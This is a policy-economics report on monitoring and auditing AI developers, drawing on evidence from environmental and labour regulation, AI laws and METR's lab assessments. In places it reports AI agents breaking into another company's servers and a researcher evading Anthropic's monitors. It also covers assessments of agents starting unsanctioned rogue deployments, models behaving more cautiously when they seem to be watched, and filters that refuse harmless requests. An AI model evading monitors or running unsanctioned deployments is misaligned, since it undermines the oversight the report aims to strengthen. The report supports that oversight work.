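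The inspections led to both mitigation and concealment. The balance shifted towards concealment when inspections were predictable and when inspectors were willing to accept excuses they could not check. An AI auditor who accepts "that was only a test system" without looking at the system would create the same kind of loophole.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors would be more honest if the factories did not choose or pay them.

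Under the usual system, the audit reports were close to worthless. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent engineers who measured the same places soon afterwards found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Some auditors were probably not taking measurements at all. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost around 40,000.

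The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

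False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

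So the usual audits produced proxy compliance, while the reformed ones produced mitigation. The reform added about $420 per plant in fees, plus the cost of the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most, though they expected each to depend on the others. Without repeat measurements, for example, a factory could bribe the auditor the regulator assigned. Some false reporting continued, with the new auditors putting 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' measurements.

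Assigning the auditor centrally may fail if the audited party can pay the auditor in another way. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where outside firms run the air-monitoring stations. The cities did not choose these firms but could sign other contracts with them. A reform of the monitoring system led to more such contracts in cities where officials were young enough to hope for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed a contract. The paper interprets this as capture, since the city had become a customer of the firm that measured it. AI auditors may have similar conflicts of interest if they also sell consulting or software to the developer, or depend on it for access to its next model.

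### More inspections, aimed at the wrong plants

While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers tested a simpler change in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

Their explanation is that the random visits found few of the extreme violators that the regulator was most likely to punish. An extra inspection does little to deter a plant when the likely penalty is only a warning letter. In the terms used earlier, the regulator had raised *p* at plants where *F* was small.

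When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

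A reserve of random checks is still worth having, but it may not change conduct much, and the payer should judge it mainly by the information it provides. The Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution even though it targeted its visits, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better measurement would have reduced emissions. This fits the audit experiment, in which more truthful reports led plants to pollute less.

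### Cleaner air every sixth day

Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year in advance. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run on this schedule and $41,000 with daily measurements, so the schedule saves about $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites.

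*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that measured pollution one day in six. The air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days. The gap grew to over 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the legal limit for the annual average, and disappeared when it had been far below. Around sites that measured every day, there was no gap between the same days of the six-day cycle. When a monitoring site closed, pollution on its former monitoring days rose to the level of the other days.

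That last result shows that polluters cut back on monitored days rather than moving the pollution to other days. The air was cleaner only one day in six, so the 1.6 per cent gap lowered average pollution by less than 0.3 per cent. The official record understated pollution by about 1.3 per cent on average and about 6 per cent in the worst periods. This is proxy compliance, with a little real mitigation on monitored days.

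Local governments seem to have helped. The EPA judges whole counties, and a county that fails can lose federal money for roads. Zou looked at 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less or save energy because of bad air. Officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the warnings. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-products factories, which often run well below capacity and can easily postpone work. Power stations that run around the clock can't do so as easily. AI developers are more like the wood factories because they can switch filters on and off quickly.

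At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs that polluters could still exploit that schedule in some places. More frequent monitoring seems to have helped here, but it may have backfired in Chile. One likely reason is that fish vendors learned something each time inspectors searched their stalls, while an air monitor works the same way however often it runs. Daily measurement also leaves no day on which to pollute unseen. An automated monitor that reads all of an AI system's traffic has the same advantage, as long as the developer can't learn what it misses. Repeated visits by human auditors are closer to the Chilean case.

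Some local governments may have gone further and switched the monitors off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) compared the times when monitors were not running with the air-quality alerts that local governments issued from their own forecasts. If monitors tend to stop just when officials expect bad air, breakdowns are an unlikely explanation. The paper examined more than 1,300 monitors and found groups that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Switching them off would be concealment, which was possible because the governments ran the monitors used to judge them.

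Anyone who pays for AI monitoring could run a similar test cheaply by asking for a record of every interruption and comparing it with the dates of model launches, risky experiments and known incidents. The test needs many interruptions to be convincing. A single long gap, like the one in Anthropic's filters for contractors, can't show whether the timing was a coincidence.

### How much applies to a few large AI developers?

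Where researchers had a second source of information, the ordinary measure looked too good:

| Setting | Ordinary measure | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers | City found 1 violation at 32 companies | State auditors found 17 potential violations |
| Chilean fish stalls | Inspections cut open sales of fresh hake by 18 points | Sales in any form fell by 13 points, which could be chance |
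| Gujarat factories, usual audits | 7% above the particulate limit | 59% above the limit |
| US air monitors, every sixth day | Readings from monitored days only | Pollution 1.6% higher on other days |

The errors range from trivial to enormous, so a payer has no standard correction to apply to a developer's figures. Neither the follow-up to Gender Shades nor the Transparency Index had a second source, so their apparent improvements are best read as an upper limit on how much the underlying harm fell.

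A second source is harder to get for a frontier developer than for a factory. Auditors can copy the Chilean shoppers by opening ordinary accounts and using the public product as customers, but they can't do this for models that only the developer's staff use. Outsiders can't observe those models remotely, as they can a factory by satellite, so they depend on access that the developer grants or on employees who come forward.

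The small number of developers also makes experiments difficult. Suppose a regulator picks three of six developers at random for closer monitoring, and all three then improve more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even this result would arise by chance one time in 20. The regulator would learn almost nothing from a weaker result. It could do better by randomising across products or weeks within each developer, but a developer that knows about the experiment may change how it treats all its products. There are enough deployers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

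Large developers probably learn faster than fish sellers, because they employ people who understand monitoring better than most inspectors do, and they often run the monitor themselves. But they also have more customers and investors to lose, and more staff who might report wrongdoing. It is hard to say which difference matters more. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, but a company's response to a public embarrassment is poor evidence of how it would respond to routine checks.

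The finding about auditors' pay seems the most likely to apply to AI, because it depends on auditors' incentives, which are much the same whether the client makes dye or language models. AI developers usually choose their own outside assessors, as OpenAI did in November 2026, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A central fund and random repeat checks would reduce this problem, but few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier model, so random assignment would have few assessors to choose from.

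The finding about predictable checks should also apply to filters, safety staffing and anything else a developer can change quickly, but less so to a model's trained behaviour. The lesson about targeting is the hardest to follow. The Gujarat regulator could target its inspections because it had years of records on each plant, but AI regulators have few such records and the models change every few months.

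It is uncertain whether any of these effects last. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention a scheme in India that penalised nurses for missing work. It succeeded at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect. The Chilean experiment lasted a month and the Gujarat audits two years, so neither could rule out a similar decline.

These studies also concern harms that happen all the time. Researchers could count hake on sale or measure soot on any working day, and factories could see that pollution brought penalties. None of the studies shows how a company responds when the harm is a disaster that may happen once in ten years, or never. A developer could neglect that risk for years without any measure getting worse.

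## How do regulators and auditors weigh the cost of monitoring?

Regulators have estimated what some of their rules cost companies, but not how much harm the rules prevent by making companies more careful. Under these rules, the largest fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue is about $600 million in the European Union and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Outside auditors cannot fine anyone, and they negotiate with the company over how much they may see and publish. The company usually has the stronger position.

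### What the laws require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to carry out post-market monitoring, which means tracking a system after it goes on sale. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use that data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Much of the data may have to come from records kept by the customers who deploy the system.

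Providers do not have to do this yet, because the EU deferred the high-risk rules that were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 set December 2027 as the latest date for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a hired auditor, it can also fine a developer that refuses to let it examine a model.

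California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so.

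None of these laws sets a minimum coverage or recall for monitors. A developer could therefore comply with them while using a monitor that misses most harm, as long as the developer had not promised better. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap.

### How much can the fines deter?

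| Law | Largest fine | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% to 0.015% |

A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Even for a developer that barely reaches the $500 million threshold, it is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

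If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the expected fine is even smaller, at $300,000 per violation. A developer that cared only about fines would not spend $10 million on better monitoring unless it prevented at least 34 violations. The expected cost of the largest EU fine is $180 million, and even a tenth of that would justify the spending. But the Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so developers have little idea how often it will use them or how large its fines will be.

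California's fines are also poorly targeted if the aim is to reduce harm. A developer can be fined for failing to publish its framework, failing to report an incident, making false statements about risk, or breaking its own framework, but not for the harm itself. A developer that promises to monitor all its internal use risks a fine for every gap, and it can avoid that risk by making a vaguer promise, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less even as it makes their promises more credible.

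Other laws can add to the penalty. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a planned sale of shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic warns in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Investors can sue over a misleading registration statement, and their losses could far exceed $1 million. This liability gives a company a strong reason to disclose gaps in its monitoring, but not necessarily to close them.

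### When a duty to report makes it safer not to look

Developers have little time to report an incident once they know about it. For high-risk systems in the EU, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

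California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic would have met this deadline, because it reported the tip nine days after discovering it, even though 81 days had passed since the tip. A developer that never found the tip would have had nothing to report. A duty to report can therefore discourage monitoring unless someone also checks whether the developer is looking for incidents. An annual audit could check this by planting failures and seeing whether the developer finds them.

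The false tip would not have counted anyway. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

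New York has adopted the same definition. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the break-in would probably count only under the last of these, if at all. The EU's definition for high-risk systems includes serious harm to property but excludes near misses, because it requires actual harm.

Leaving near misses out of reporting rules saves companies paperwork but discards the most plentiful evidence. Suppose one in 50 dangerous events becomes a serious incident and the rest are near misses. A regulator that hears of both gets about 50 times as many reports as one that hears only of serious incidents, and can notice a new problem much sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

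Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. This is another reason for companies to pay for a complaints line.

### What officials count as a cost and as a benefit

The Commission's main estimate, in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, was that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking that the system complied would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Organisations that use such a system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

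These figures cover all the high-risk requirements, so monitoring accounts for only part of them. They also predate ChatGPT and give little indication of the cost of monitoring an agent that carries out thousands of actions a day. For enforcement, the Commission expected each member state to need the equivalent of one to 25 full-time staff, depending on what authorities it already had. Across 27 countries, that is the equivalent of 27 to 675 full-time staff.

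The impact assessment counts reduced risks to safety and fundamental rights as a benefit but treats that benefit as impossible to quantify, so it assigns no value to deterrence. The omission is understandable, since nobody knew how companies would react, but it can change the conclusion about whether a rule is worth having.

Suppose an AI system does €20,000 of harm a year and monitoring it costs €10,000. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of the harm and each catch prevents half of the loss, monitoring saves €3,000, and an official who counted only catches would reject it. Now suppose the provider also responds to monitoring by spending €1,000 to halve the harm. Monitoring then saves €10,000 through prevention and €1,500 through catches. After subtracting the provider's spending, the saving is €10,500, slightly more than monitoring costs. If the provider hid the harm instead, monitoring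 would save less than €3,000.

Enforcement budgets matter for the same reason. New York City's hiring law carried penalties too, but the city missed nearly all the potential violations that state auditors found. A regulator with two officials and a large maximum fine may deter less than one with 20 officials and a smaller fine, because developers will notice how rarely anyone checks.

### METR's look inside four companies

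METR tried a broader outside assessment in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

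METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against a company's efforts to stop it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

Monitoring was part of the evidence on opportunity. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent several weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from the inside got past them with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that the most advanced models would find it very difficult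 to evade the monitors because they had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. That judgement predates the decline in monitorability that AISI reported in December.

The exercise mainly required the four companies to give up staff time and share confidential information. METR accepted some restrictions to get them to take part. Each company could leave without the public being told, and could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

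These compromises probably got METR more information than it could have had otherwise, but they weakened the report's effect on the companies' conduct. The Gender Shades audit gave customers a ranking of named companies, and those companies released better products within months. Readers of METR's summary learn that monitors varied in quality but not which company had the worst one, so that company faces little pressure from its customers.

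### The same company at different levels of access

METR has assessed Anthropic several times in 2026 with different amounts of access, which gives some idea of what more access is worth.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had some non-public material, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web.

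METR's reviewers had much less information for that second report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not base this on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

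It is consistent to agree with the conclusion but reject the evidence for it. A bank with an untested alarm may be safe because no local burglar can open the vault, but the alarm has to work once a better burglar arrives. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version therefore gave outsiders too favourable an impression of the monitors, even if its conclusion was right.

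In November METR published a closer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had about 11 weeks of company data and interviews with employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

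With more access, METR produced more specific findings, but the public could check less of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they did when it worked from a document. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

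### Audits, resident supervisors and data feeds

A periodic audit is the cheapest way to bring in outsiders. If an auditor costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a team of six working for 11 weeks costs about $380,000. The team can investigate a question in depth, but an audit on a known date has the usual weaknesses, such as giving the developer time to prepare.

Resident supervisors stay with one company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time on reports that the banks sent daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. They also met regularly with managers and made unscheduled inquiries. At the same $300,000 each, 20 supervisors would cost $6 million a year per developer, or $36 million for six developers. Financial regulators usually recover such costs through fees on the companies they supervise.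 For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $6 million fee would be 0.03 per cent of revenue.

The third possibility is an automated data feed. In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority receives reports of every securities transaction and searches them by computer for signs of manipulation. An AI regulator could receive similar reports on how many systems a monitor covers, how many flags staff followed up and when the monitor was off. This would be cheap to run once everyone used the same format. But a common format would be harder to agree on than it is for share trades, which all have a price, a quantity and a time, because developers do not yet agree on what counts as an incident. A feed would also miss anything its designers did not think to include.

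| Model | Assumed yearly cost per developer | What it reveals best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by six people for 11 weeks | $380,000 | Answers to a specific question | Little information between visits |
| Six embedded evaluators | $1.8 million | How the company makes decisions | Too few people to read everything |
| Twenty resident supervisors | $6 million | Gradual changes in conduct | Supervisors may grow too friendly with staff |
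| Automated data feed | Mostly the one-time cost of building it | Gaps in coverage and sudden changes | Misses what nobody thought to measure |

Data feeds and supervisors work best together. If a feed shows that a monitor stopped for three days, a supervisor can ask why. Staff would cost little compared with a frontier developer's revenue. The bigger obstacles are that regulators would struggle to find enough qualified people and companies would have to disclose far more than they do now.

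### Can six people supervise a frontier developer?

Anthropic began something close to resident supervision in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic gives two lower tiers of evaluators less access, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

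Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them. Evaluators can see the confidential evidence and report their conclusions. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed this access and hoped other developers would offer it too. Strand considers a rogue model a business risk, so he thinks oversight also benefits the company.

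Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied in the same article that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell worries that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Six evaluators who did nothing but read, at five minutes per transcript and 1,800 hours a year each, would get through about 130,000 transcripts a year, or one in 3,700 of those that Anthropic scanned for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). So they have to rely on AI to do most of the reading, or on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to look.

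Still, outsiders can be useful without reading everything. Anthropic's staff found the fourth cybersecurity incident while preparing transcripts for METR. Having to explain a system to someone else can expose gaps its builders had stopped noticing.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to data. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving auditors a million documents is no better than giving them nothing. But he worries about auditors who have desks in the office and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, calls this closeness a recipe for "cultural capture". Bank supervisors have the same problem, although their presence in a bank rests on law rather than the bank's goodwill.

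Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it does receive free access to models, and it needs companies to keep granting that access. The objection about authority is the strongest, because METR can warn the public but cannot make Anthropic change anything. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the general point that audits supply information and someone else has to act on it.

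A model may also behave better for an auditor who appears to work at the company. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. Embedded evaluators should therefore read logs of ordinary use as well as run their own tests. Chiodo recommends sampling logs in this way, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that it does not reveal new problems before they happen. Tests can do that, but logs can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, so an evaluator with a limited budget needs some of each.

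### Secrecy, burden and standards that come too early

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November report. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would show rivals how to do the same and so increase the risk that METR is worried about.

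This is a good argument for hiding research methods but a weaker one for hiding the quality of monitoring. Knowing that a monitor covers 80 per cent of internal use doesn't help a rival build a faster model. An attacker might want to know which 20 per cent is unmonitored, so a developer could publish the percentage and disclose the gaps only to evaluators. Krywko notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to influence redactions anyway. Evaluators with the right to disclose every redaction, as METR has, can at least show readers how often redactions happen.

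A developer can also lose customers by monitoring strictly. In a reply that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei explains that Anthropic wants almost no dangerous biology requests to get through, so its filters block many harmless ones. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei still thinks the strict filters are worth it. A legal minimum for all developers would reduce the disadvantage, but a badly chosen one would make them all refuse legitimate work.

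Some of the disagreement is about which government should set the rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. One national standard would spare companies from following several sets of deadlines and definitions. Zvi considers the draft stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. At the federal level, outside evaluation currently depends on a pledge made in a White House agreement, and UA.News lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the signatories.

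Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because users whose conversations are read by an auditor have not agreed to it and individually gain little from it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names from logs does not fully protect users, since attackers can sometimes still identify them. Data feeds that carry only counts avoid most of this problem. Embedded evaluators avoid some of it if they read summaries first and open a conversation only for a specific reason.

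Any of these arrangements could also become mandatory before anyone knows how to do it well. Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and practitioners told NIST much the same about monitoring in general. If Illinois fixed a detailed checklist in 2028, developers might spend years satisfying it after it had stopped measuring anything important. But waiting for agreement also has a drawback, because nobody can develop a good standard without records to learn from. A regulator could start by requiring developers to record what each monitor covers, when it was off and how many planted failures it caught. Those records would remain useful if the standard later changed, and most of them cost little to keep.

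## How do developers' reactions change the best level of spending?

In the example below, a payer should spend $11.5 million a year on monitoring a developer that doesn't react, $8.2 million on one that reacts by reducing harm, and $1.4 million on one that reacts by hiding it. The monitor, its price and the harm at stake are the same in all three cases.

### The budget rule

Society pays for monitoring (*m*), for the developer's mitigation (*e*) and for the harm that remains. There are *q* harms a year with an average loss of *H*, and a monitor catches each one with probability *p* and so saves a share *s* of the loss. The total is

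cost = *m* + *e* + *qH*(1 − *sp*)

The penalty *F* is missing because a fine only moves money from the developer to the government. The fine still affects the total through the developer's choice of *e*, which determines *q*. Lost business is mostly a transfer too, if the customers switch to a rival.

The payer should keep spending until the last dollar of monitoring returns exactly one dollar:

*qHsp*′ + [−*q*′*H*(1 − *sp*) − *e*′] = 1

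The primes mark the change from one more dollar of monitoring. The first term is the detection value. The bracket is the reaction value, which is the harm the developer prevents in response minus what it spends to prevent it. When harms fall, *q*′ is negative, so −*q*′ is positive. If the developer doesn't react, the bracket is zero and the formula becomes the baseline rule.

### One developer, three reactions

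Suppose a developer's model causes two serious harms a year if nobody does anything, and each costs $50 million. Catching one saves half of that. The developer loses $20 million for each harm that someone catches, and every $10 million it spends on mitigation prevents about 63 per cent of the remaining harms. With *m* in millions of dollars, the detection probability is

*p* = 1 − exp(−*m*/5)

so $5 million buys a 63 per cent chance of detection and $10 million buys 86 per cent. With no monitoring at all, society loses $100 million a year.

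If the developer doesn't react, the total cost is *m* + 100 − 50*p*. This is lowest when *m* is 11.5, where the last dollar spent on monitoring saves a dollar and the detection probability is 90 per cent.

A developer that mitigates cuts its harms to *k*/(*pF*), as derived earlier, which is 0.5/*p* here. It does so only once *p* passes *k*/(*q*₀*F*) = 10/(2 × 20) = 25 per cent. Beyond that point the total cost is

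*m* + 10 ln(4*p*) + 25/*p* − 12.5

where ln is the natural logarithm and the second term is the developer's spending. The cost is lowest at a detection probability of 81 per cent, which takes $8.2 million of monitoring.

Now suppose the developer only conceals harms, at the same price. Every $10 million it spends hides about 63 per cent of the harms still in view, and nobody catches a hidden one. The developer again starts when *p*, the share of visible harms the monitor catches, reaches 25 per cent. It then reduces the visible harms to 0.5/*p*, so the monitor catches half a harm a year however much more the payer spends. The total cost is then *m* + 10 ln(4*p*) + 87.5, which rises with *m*. The payer should therefore stop at $1.4 million, where concealment would begin.

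| Developer's reaction | Monitoring | Developer's spending | Remaining loss | Total cost | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.5m | $0 | $55.0m | $66.5m | 2 |
| Mitigation | $8.2m | $11.7m | $18.5m | $38.4m | 0.62 |
| Concealment | $1.4m | $0 | $87.5m | $88.9m | 2 |

The developer in the last row hides nothing because the payer has kept detection just low enough that hiding isn't worth the money. An observer might wrongly conclude that the developer is honest and the monitoring budget is far too small.

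The last row depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor never catches hidden harms. If it caught them half as often as visible ones, developers would start concealing harms only at a detection probability of 50 per cent. The best budget would rise to $3.5 million and the total cost would fall to $78.5 million.

### What each dollar returns

The returns change abruptly when the developer starts to mitigate:

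| Monitoring budget | Detection probability | Detection value of the next dollar | Reaction value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under $1.4m | 25% | $7.50 | $0 |
| Just over $1.4m | 25% | $7.50 | $46.50 |
| $3.5m | 50% | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| $8.2m | 81% | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| $11.5m | 90% | $0.28 | $0.12 |

The largest returns begin just above $1.4 million, so a payer who tested budgets only up to that amount would miss them and see only the value of detection. At the best budget, the last dollar spent returns about 60 cents from detection and 40 cents from developers' reactions.

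Mitigation makes the best budget smaller here, even though it makes monitoring far more valuable. Moving from no monitoring to the best budget saves society $61.6 million if the developer mitigates and $33.5 million if it doesn't react. But mitigation also leaves fewer harms to catch, so the last few million dollars spent on monitoring achieve less.

The share of the loss that a catch saves, *s*, does not affect the best monitoring budget when the developer mitigates. The monitor catches half a harm a year at any budget above the threshold, so catches save a total of $12.5 million whether the payer spends $3 million or $10 million. A higher *s* raises the detection value of the last dollar and lowers its reaction value by the same amount. The payer needs to know *s* to decide whether to monitor at all, but not to choose between two budgets above the threshold.

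The cost of handling each case has a similar effect. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell distinguish fixed enforcement costs from those that arise with each case, and show that the best detection probability depends on both. If handling each detected harm cost $5 million here, the best budget for a developer that doesn't react would drop from $11.5 million to $10.4 million. The best budget for one that mitigates would stay at $8.2 million, because the number of cases doesn't depend on the budget. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the fine should rise to reflect the cost per case, so that offenders take it into account.

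A payer can be misled about the return on monitoring when a developer conceals harms. At a detection probability of 50 per cent, another dollar of monitoring appears likely to return $2.50 from the harms it catches. The developer responds by spending another $2 to hide enough harms to cancel that entire return. By the same accounting, society loses $3 in total, made up of the dollar spent on monitoring and the $2 spent on hiding harms.

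### The cost of guessing wrong

Payers rarely know in advance how a developer will react. This table gives the total cost if the payer picks a budget and the developer then reacts in each of the three ways:

| Monitoring budget | No reaction | Mitigation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100.0m | $100.0m | $100.0m |
| $1.4m | $88.9m | $88.9m | $88.9m |
| $8.2m | $67.9m | $38.4m | $107.5m |
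| $11.5m | $66.5m | $39.6m | $111.8m |

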